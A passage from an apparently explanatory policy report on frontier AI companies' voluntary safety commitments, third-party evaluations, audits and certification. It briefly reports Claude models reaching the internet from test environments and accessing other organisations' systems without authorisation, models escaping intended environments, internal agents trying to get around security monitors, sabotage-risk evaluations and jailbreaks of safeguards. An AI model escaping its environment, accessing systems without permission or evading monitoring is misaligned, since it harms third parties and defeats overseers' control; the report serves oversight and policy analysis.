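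The wording on outsiders is much looser. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations and take advice on their thresholds from trusted bodies, as appropriate. They also promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess the risks, judge the framework and check that the company follows it, so a company that involves none of them could keep the promise by saying so.

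The two governments convened the companies, secured their promises and announced who had signed, but nothing in the commitments lets either government approve a framework, inspect a company or remove a signatory.

### Who has published a framework

The latest full count is in the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It lists twelve companies with published frameworks, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one.

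| By December 2025 | First sixteen signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| **Had published a framework** | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| **Had not** | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

That count is now a year old, and some of the eight may have published since.

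The deadline seems to have had an effect. Companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Some were late. The xAI framework listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, though companies revise these documents and this may not have been xAI's first version. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that rated the signatories' policies, concluded that companies had fallen short of their promises. In a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy, however, it credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

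*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, offers a partial explanation in *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). It says that published self-governance policies are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies rely on such policies less because China already regulates advanced AI. But that can't explain the other five companies, which are based in the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

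Some of the eight might reply that they don't build frontier models. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several of these companies have never been among the leading developers. That argument is somewhat convincing for the promises about testing and thresholds, but less so for the promise to publish, because every signatory agreed to publish by a set date.

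The missing frameworks also suggest that companies lose little by breaking these promises. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, so a company that hasn't will almost certainly be found out. Eight of the twenty companies still had not published one, presumably because they expected to lose very little.

Counting documents also can't show whether the twelve companies that published frameworks are keeping their other promises. On a strict reading, the text of some frameworks doesn't meet the Seoul terms. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the companies often described acceptable risk in terms that can't be measured, which Stelling and colleagues criticised.

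### A joint promise to write first-party codes

The Seoul commitments could reasonably be called a weak second-party standard. All the signatories share them, no single company can rewrite them, and they are specific enough for outsiders to judge a framework against them, as the Midas Project did. For example, a company that published a framework without any thresholds would clearly have broken its commitment.

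A second-party standard needs an association behind it, but the Seoul signatories don't have one. They have no secretariat to interpret unclear wording, no procedure for amending the text and no membership to lose. Two governments brought them together but did not take on a continuing role as standard-setter.

The more important objection is about what the shared rules leave out. Suppose twenty timber companies sign a letter at a government ministry, each promising to write and publish a forest policy specifying how wide a strip of trees the company will leave along streams. One company chooses thirty metres and another chooses one. The letter is shared, but a buyer who wants to know what will happen to a particular stream has to read the company's own policy and trust the company to follow it.

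Under Parikh's distinction between performance and systems standards, the Seoul commitments resemble a systems standard, since companies agreed to have certain procedures without agreeing on a minimum level of safety. It is a thin one, because nobody assesses compliance. The rules that decide whether a company releases a model belong in the top left corner of the table of nine combinations, where the company writes the standard and checks its own compliance. None of the checking is shared, as the label "hybrid" might suggest, though the label would be defensible because the duty to have a framework is shared.

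In July 2026, a review panel for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near their danger thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic and OpenAI now make some of their promises conditional on what their rivals do. It is unclear whether these changes to the frameworks are compatible with a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds.

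The companies can argue that they are. The signatories agreed that their approaches could evolve if they explained the changes in public, and Anthropic and OpenAI both did. The signatories also left themselves free to define thresholds by capabilities, safeguards, deployment contexts or "other relevant risk factors". A company could say that the dangers its rivals already pose are one such factor, so a model that adds little to those dangers stays under the threshold.

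Critics can answer that the signatories' stated reason for allowing change was the evolving state of the science, not competition. They can add that a threshold hardly limits anyone if it rises whenever a rival behaves badly. The critics seem to have the better reading of the text, but this makes no practical difference because no one has the authority to settle the dispute.

### The Frontier Model Forum

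An industry association could fill some of these gaps. The Frontier Model Forum, set up in 2023, has the legal form of one, as a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its members fund it through fees and oversee it through an operating board of their representatives. It says it does not lobby. Its stated tasks are to identify best practices, support the development of standards, advance research and help companies, governments and academics share information.

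The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out what a company must do to join them:

- show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale;
- acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks;
- show that it has safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release;
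- support safety research, including outside evaluations;
- take part in the Forum's work and help to pay for it for at least three years.

Some developers might fail these conditions. But like the Seoul promises, they require a company to have a process and let the company design it. A member whose reviews could delay a release, but never do, would still qualify. The four companies that the reviewers criticised in July 2026 are all Forum members (Google DeepMind through Google), and softening a promise to pause does not obviously breach any of the conditions.

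The conditions also apply to joining. The membership page doesn't mention any later check that a company still meets them, or any procedure for suspending or expelling one that doesn't. The Forum's bylaws may provide for expulsion, but an outsider can't tell from the published terms what would get a member expelled.

The Forum mostly produces advice. It publishes issue briefs, technical reports and comments on public policy, and it runs workstreams on biological, nuclear and cyber risks, AI security and safety frameworks. Its series on frameworks covers thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and outside assessments. The Forum says its report on outside assessments mainly describes what members do or have considered, "rather than prescribed standards".

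The members accepted one firmer obligation in March 2025, when they signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in frontier models (such as new jailbreaks), attempts to steal or manipulate the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This could prevent a good deal of damage, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. The agreement covers only information-sharing, so each company still decides how to test and release its models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* mentions no penalty for a member that fails to share.

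To set a second-party standard, the Forum would have to turn some of its descriptions into requirements and make them a condition of membership. For example, if it had required models with the most dangerous cyber abilities to refuse at least 95 per cent of forbidden requests in an agreed test, OpenAI's Astra might have failed, since it refused 91.5 per cent in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI would then have had to improve the safeguards, persuade the other members to change the rule, or leave.

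That would be enough to make the standard second-party, since an association's code is second-party even if each member reports on itself. To make the standard credible, the Forum would also need a way to discover breaches, a penalty that members would mind, and a rule that stops the accused company from blocking the decision. The last may be the hardest, because the board consists of the members' own representatives. The chemical industry's association faced similar choices with Responsible Care.

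The Forum would also need more members. Only six of the twenty Seoul signatories belong to it, and xAI, Nvidia, Mistral AI and every Chinese developer are not members. A strict rule that applied to only six companies might make them safer but give their competitors an advantage.

Three of the members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are working on a separate standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They have provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. It would set standards for testing models before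 release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Li, in a Chinese-language report for the news site Wallstreetcn, adds that it would also settle how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, which the Seoul commitments do not do.

If it opens on these terms, the authority will be the first industry body that aims to write second-party standards for frontier AI. Its enforcement powers are still undecided, and FINRA's would be hard to copy. FINRA can fine firms and bar people from the business because American law requires most brokers to belong to it, whereas an AI company could decline to join the new authority. Meta is not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, according to Li. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President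 Trump against the idea of such a body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

### How companies kept an earlier joint promise

There is good evidence about how well companies have kept the commitments that the White House secured in 2023, but nobody has yet measured compliance with all of the Seoul commitments in the same detail. Seven companies signed the eight White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments range from red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) to research on the risks to society. They are closely comparable to Seoul's because the Seoul signatories also promised to follow eight "current best practices" that match the White House list item by item.

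Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched for anything the sixteen companies had published about each indicator by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

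The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple bottom with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero in this area, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, which can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others scored above 67.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government.

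The best result, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half of the companies didn't make models that produce either, and most of those passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent, which is still the highest for any commitment. It may be relevant that most of these eight were helping to run a coalition with a shared technical standard for such labels, which gave them an agreed way to keep the commitment.

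These scores measure disclosure. Companies had promised to publish only some of this information, and a company with excellent security might have good reasons for not describing it. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company's actual compliance could be higher than its score. It could also be lower, because the researchers accepted companies' own accounts of what they did. The researchers also had no scores from before 2023, so they couldn't tell whether signing had changed anything, since a company might have tested its models for dangerous abilities anyway.

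The study contains one hopeful sign for industry associations. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum, which accounts for about 3 percentage points of the gap.

The rest of the gap may have little to do with the Forum's influence. The Forum admits only companies that already have safety guidelines and review processes, and its members are among the world's richest developers, with large teams to write and publish documents. All six also signed in the first round, so it is hard to separate the effect of membership from that of signing early. The only other company in that round, Inflection AI, scored 37 per cent, which suggests that signing early was not enough, though one company is very thin evidence. To show that the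 Forum improves its members, researchers would need to find that companies did better after joining than similar companies that stayed out.

Wang and colleagues blame much of the poor performance on the design of the commitments. The wording was vague, some promises made little sense for companies that don't develop their own models, and the White House set up no way to monitor the results. They recommend that companies say in advance what would count as keeping a promise and report on it after, for example, six months. The Seoul commitments were an improvement in one respect, because companies agreed to produce a particular document by a particular date, so outsiders could see who had done it. But outsiders still had no comparable way to see whether a company then followed its document.

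### The Paris Call of November 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, is the newest large pledge to cite Seoul as part of its groundwork. The French president's office published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A Canadian government list, reported in Turkish by Anadolu Ajansı, has six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Call remains open to new signatories.

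As written, the Paris Call goes much further than the Seoul commitments on who writes the rules and who checks them. Its signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. Those authorities would oversee compliance, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This fits the bottom right corner of the table, where an outside body writes the standard and an independent body checks compliance. The signatories also promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that others can compare them.

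The passage on developers' own duties is more cautious. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence later adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could reasonably conclude that its existing practices are enough. Developers' one fairly concrete promise is to have mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use, but they don't say who will test whether the mechanisms work.

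The larger promise also has a gap, because a company has nothing to comply with if its country's authorities have not established or recognised any safety standard. If they have written one into law, the company must obey it whether or not it signed in Paris. The promise adds most where an authority recognises a standard without making it compulsory. The signatories set no date for the common framework and no penalty for ignoring it, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. For now, the Call is a joint promise to accept outside standards and checks at some point, and the companies still work under their own frameworks.

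Companies can also choose which pledges to join. Google is on neither list of Paris signatories, but it had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December it was among the companies behind the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Mistral AI signed in both Seoul and Paris. In 2024 it promised to publish a safety framework by the following February, but METR's December 2025 list did not include one.

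## How independent is outside checking of AI developers?

Outsiders usually check AI developers on terms that the developers set. The developer typically chooses the assessor and decides what the assessor can see, and it may also have written the rules. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors, and they have until 31 December to do so. How much those auditors can establish depends on the kind of check they carry out, and people use "third-party" to describe at least four kinds.

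| | What the outsider checks | Against whose rules | With what access | Who publishes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model evaluation** | What a model can or will do | The evaluator's own tests, or the company's thresholds | The model, sometimes before release and without its safeguards | The evaluator or the company, often after the company has reviewed the text |
| **Compliance review** | Whether the company followed its safety framework | The company's | Internal records and, ideally, staff | Usually up to the company |
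| **Audit of the whole company** | Models, security and decision-making together | The company's policies, the law and good industry practice | Extensive confidential information | Auditor or company, in summary; the board gets the full report |
| **Certification** | Whether the company meets a public standard | A standards body's | Documents, interviews and samples of records | The certifier issues a certificate; the detailed findings stay private |

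A good result in one row is weak evidence of good results in the others. For example, a model can pass every outside test even if the company that built it ignores half of its own framework. Following the framework fully also doesn't guarantee that the models the company releases are safe.

### Testing the model

Most outside checking of frontier AI is model evaluation. METR, the non-profit that counted the published frameworks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It assessed the risk that the model could greatly speed up AI research, operate beyond human control, or sabotage the people using it. OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had built the model. METR concluded, partly from OpenAI's answers, that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of these ways.

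METR chose its own tests, so it had a good deal of independence. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this, but a reader can't know whether OpenAI would have approved a more alarming report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can try. It also says that when developers grant deeper access, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time, seldom disclose its terms, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

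Government institutes depend less than private groups on the companies' goodwill for their income, and they can bring in expertise that those groups lack. In September 2025 OpenAI described tests by two of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined these flaws with an attack on the model could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day. The British testers, who had access to unreleased details of the safeguards, sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around them.

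These tests made a product safer. However, the institutes tested at OpenAI's invitation, and the public learned about the results from OpenAI. A government tester also may not be a third party in the ISO/IEC sense, because ISO/IEC counts some regulators as representatives of users, and governments are large customers for AI.

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives the American government more say over what it tests. Defense One (2026) reported that the order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". PPC Land reported that a draft had proposed a 90-day window for reviewing these models, and that the signed version allows 30 days. Fortune (2026) described the draft as a voluntary collaboration with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Private evaluators can't decide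 which models qualify for scrutiny, so the order changes who sets the terms. But the public can't read a classified benchmark, and customers will learn no more than before about how a model performed.

### What the industry means by third-party assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) sets out the developers' own view and gives outside assessors three functions.

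The first is confirmation, or checking the developer's work. An assessor can rerun the developer's tests, usually concentrating on surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. Reruns have revealed errors in the original tests, biased scoring and models that respond very differently to small changes in wording. An assessor can also review the method, such as by asking whether a hacking competition measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. Or the assessor can follow the developer's whole argument from the test results to the decision to release. METR did something similar in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its own models might sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning.

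In the second function, which the Forum calls robustness, outsiders examine the same safety claims with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. In the third, supplementation, outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

"Third-party" is an odd label for supplementation. The Forum acknowledges that supplementation is less about evaluating the developer's claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity during busy periods. If the specialists work under the developer's direction, ISO/IEC would class the result as first-party. A company that reports "third-party assessment" might therefore mean that an outside team tried to disprove its claims, or that outside specialists briefly helped with its own testing.

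The report also excludes "broader AI auditing practices" and assessments of regulatory compliance, so it does not cover whether a company keeps its promises. Developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deep the assessments go. The Forum gives some fair reasons for caution: few organisations can do this work securely, full replication is expensive, and models don't give the same answer every time. It also notes that results from different assessors are hard to compare because there are no technical standards for these tests, though its own members are among the few organisations that could address this.

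### Reviewing whether the company kept its framework

A compliance review examines the company's conduct. For OpenAI's Astra, a model evaluator could repeat the jailbreak tests and confirm the refusal rate that OpenAI reported. A compliance reviewer would ask what minimum refusal rate OpenAI had set, whether it chose that figure before seeing the score, and whether it stopped as much work on the model as the framework required.

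Homewood and colleagues make the fullest case for such reviews in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They argue that reviews would lead companies to comply with their frameworks more often and would reassure people inside and outside the company. A director or safety researcher at a large developer may know little about what another team did last month, and currently has to rely on the executives' account.

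The paper also discusses three drawbacks of outside review. A reviewer who has seen a company's secrets could leak them, the review takes money and staff time, and a bad result damages the company's reputation. Homewood and colleagues think practices from other industries can reduce all three. But the risk to reputation is partly desirable, because the prospect of a bad review would give a company little reason to behave better if the review did it no harm.

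Most of the difficulty is in the design, and the paper covers six design questions. It suggests a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" answer to each, so a company could be strict on one question and cautious on another.

- **Who conducts the review?** An accounting firm has long experience of testing whether people followed a procedure. A safety research group is more likely to notice that the procedure was a poor one.
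- **What can the reviewer see?** Someone who reads only the documents that the company selects will miss whatever the staff would have mentioned in an interview.
- **How does the reviewer judge compliance?** A deadline allows a yes or a no. A promise of "adequate" safeguards needs an opinion, and the company may dispute it.
- **What do outsiders learn?** The company could publish the full findings, a summary, or only the fact that a review took place.
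- **What happens next?** The findings could be advice for next year, or the company could agree in advance to hold back a model until it has corrected a serious breach.
- **When does the review take place?** An annual review is cheaper, but it may uncover a skipped test months after the model's release.

Anthropic's promised yearly review is the clearest existing commitment to outside review. It checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so it is near the minimalist end of the ways a reviewer can judge compliance. It could have caught the testing deadline Anthropic missed in 2024, but it would not catch a badly chosen deadline.

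### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want a broader outside check, which they call a frontier AI audit. Auditors would use confidential information to rigorously verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would also include models that the company uses only internally.

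One argument for auditing a company as a whole is that checking its components separately can mislead. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack, and a security firm finds that the company's customer database is well protected. The company's own engineers use a lightly monitored copy of the model with the refusals removed, and neither the evaluator nor the security firm has examined it. An auditor responsible for the whole company should find that copy.

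Audits vary widely in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a reader should place in an audit's conclusion.

- **AAL-1:** The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
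- **AAL-2:** The auditor gets more confidential information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust, and assesses risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes still less for granted while examining the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. Nobody can yet do this, for both technical and organisational reasons.
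- **AAL-4:** The auditor can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. This isn't feasible yet either.

The levels might differ in how an auditor would check OpenAI's statement that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in 2026. At AAL-1, the auditor might accept the company's account. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare it with computing records and question the engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that nobody had altered the records or continued training in a data centre the auditor didn't know about.

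In January 2026, when the paper appeared, the best outside checking of AI developers was on the lowest of four levels, and most was presumably below even that. This judgement comes from people who know the field well. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably get more work if auditing expanded. That is a reason to be a little careful with their recommendations, but less of a reason to doubt their assessment of current practice, since several of them do this checking themselves and had no obvious motive to belittle it.

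Brundage and colleagues propose strict rules for auditor independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies, and standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an audit firm would have to wait before starting. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would choose their own criteria where necessary, and each finding would lapse when the facts behind it change, because a new version of a model can make an earlier finding wrong.

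They would add a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation system for frontier AI auditors. One already exists for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a more general standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation manages its work with AI. An accreditation body checks the certification bodies, which examine an organisation's documents, visit to see whether people follow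 them, and return each year while the three-year certificate lasts.

Several frontier developers hold certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one from the American certifier Schellman. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have them for particular products or cloud services, such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

These certificates belong in the bottom right corner of the table of nine combinations, because an international body wrote the standard and an accredited outsider checks compliance. They fit that corner better than anything else in frontier AI, but a reader can learn very little from them about whether a model is safe.

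ISO/IEC 42001 is what Parikh calls a systems standard. It requires an organisation to assess its risks, but the organisation decides how much risk to accept and which parts of its business the certificate covers. It can also leave out controls on the standard's list if it explains why. The standard sets no minimum refusal rate and no limit on how much help a model may give someone making a biological weapon. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer mortgage questions can hold the same certificate as a company training the most capable AI model.

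A certificate also doesn't show that a company has followed its safety framework. The certifier has no duty to test every promise in a separate document, and a good management system can still have ordinary lapses, which it is supposed to find and correct. Anthropic received its certificate three months after reporting that it had broken several of its own rules. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by September 2026 the company had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Anthropic may well have managed these incidents properly, but the certificate didn't mean that they couldn't happen.

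### The White House accord

Incidents like these led to the most prominent promise of outside checking so far. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their intended environment, Mascellino notes. The text promises four layers of control:

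- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models themselves;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

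The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed to the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" convene the board committee to review compliance. The White House lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which signed in September; Elon Musk runs both companies.

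Each company writes its own controls and decides what they are intended to do. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the external auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The accord also came largely from the industry. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg's account that the company leaders drafted the list of principles. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually produce common rules.

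The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. This could work well if the auditor helps make the standards clear enough to test, but it could also leave the auditor checking rules they helped write.

**The company picks the auditor and, if "hire" has its ordinary meaning, pays the fee.** The accord doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need or which ties to the company would disqualify them. Its phrase "auditor or evaluator" appears to allow a model-testing group as well as an audit firm, so two companies could keep the promise with quite different checks. Field experiments in other industries suggest that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report.

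In November Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, complained of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the AI auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business if accreditation became a requirement, but her question is still a good one. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might certify auditors, but it isn't due to open until after the companies have hired theirs.

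Stan points out that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive no findings for two years and still have met the deadline. If the board committee meets by the end of January, it will probably have little from the auditors to discuss.

**The board committee sees the results.** None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. Some confidentiality is sensible, since a detailed list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards would help attackers. But Brundage and colleagues propose a simple compromise in which the board reads the full report and the public gets a redacted one. Independent directors are a useful audience, though their independence has limits. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and so can decide who sits on the board.

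**If a company fails the audit, the committee is supposed to make sure it fixes the problem.** The accord sets no outside penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries a description of it as nonbinding. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be policing each other. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of the models. He did not mention the FTC, whose remit includes deceptive claims. The accord leaves open the option of making its measures law later.

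Set against the jobs that make up a certification scheme, the accord provides one of them properly and parts of two others.

| Job | Under the accord |
|---|---|
| **Setting the standard** | Each company sets its own; the companies will meet to discuss common standards |
| **Assessing** | An independent external auditor or evaluator |
| **Paying the assessor** | The company |
| **Issuing a certificate** | Nobody |
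| **Accrediting the assessors** | Nobody |
| **Monitoring afterwards** | An internal team and a board committee; no schedule for further outside audits |
| **Telling the public** | No requirement |

The accord covers the relevant dangers, including models that break into other people's computers, but lets the company set its own standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is a public standard with accredited certifiers who can withdraw a company's certificate, but the company still decides which dangers are acceptable. A company could therefore satisfy both without anyone outside it having judged whether its safeguards were strong enough.

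### A new assessor for the same rules

When an outsider audits a company against its own rules, the assessor changes but the company still sets the standard. In the table of nine combinations, both the accord and a compliance review move a company from the top left corner to the top right.

When developers set their own standards, honest auditors can give a better report to the one with weaker monitoring. For example, two developers might have internal AI agents that sometimes try to get around security. The first sets a minimum standard that its monitoring must catch 95 per cent of these attempts, and it catches 93 per cent in the auditor's tests. The second sets a standard of 50 per cent and catches 60. The first would get a bad report and the second a clean one.

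Readers would need to see both standards to understand what had happened, because the auditors' conclusions alone would lead them to trust the wrong company. The companies can see this too, and a legal department that knows an auditor will test every sentence has a reason to ask for fewer and vaguer ones. Safety frameworks already contain many phrases, such as "as appropriate", that are too vague for an auditor to find a company in breach of them.

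Any of three changes would reduce the problem without a full certification scheme. Companies could publish their minimum standards next to the auditor's conclusion. They could let the auditor comment on whether those standards were adequate, as Brundage and colleagues recommend in calling for audits against industry best practice as well as company policy. Or the six companies could use their regular meetings to agree on some common minimums, which would give the industry its first second-party standard on these risks.

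Defenders of the accord reasonably reply that audits against a company's own rules still catch broken promises. Companies have made many promises, and outsiders such as Wang and colleagues can check them only against what the companies publish. An auditor with access to training records could establish exactly which work on Astra OpenAI stopped in August 2026 and which it continued. That would settle the facts, even if people still disagreed about what "halt further development" means.

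How much an audit changes a company's incentives depends on who learns what it found. In the timber example, honesty depended partly on *q*, the chance that a false claim comes to light. An auditor who finds a breach and tells only the board raises *q* a little, because directors sometimes insist on disclosure and reports sometimes leak, but one who can publish raises it much more. The accord's audits could therefore do a lot or very little to expose broken promises, depending on the publication clause that each company will negotiate with the auditor it is paying.

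Outside auditing also has to begin before there are many qualified auditors. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found few organisations able to assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and Brundage and colleagues list the growth of the audit profession among the most urgent problems. A demanding public standard would be of little use today, because hardly anyone could audit against it. Six of the world's richest companies are now looking for auditors in the same month, and their fees will pay for people to learn how to read a training log, handle secret model weights and write a finding that a board can act on.

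That argument is persuasive as long as the early audits are serious. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and a profession that spends its first years confirming that controls operate as intended may get used to not asking whether the intended controls are any good. However, an audit firm that works for two or three of the six companies will be able to compare their private standards and see which are weakest, which nobody has known before. If the contracts allow auditors to share that comparison, even without naming the companies, the signatories would have some evidence to start from in their meetings on common standards.

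## What changes when law enforces a company's own framework?

A government can enforce a safety framework without writing it. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking the safety framework it published. New York will be able to do the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028. The frameworks remain first-party codes because each company still chooses its own rules. But a company that breaks its rules can end up in court even if no industry association or certifier was involved.

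### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

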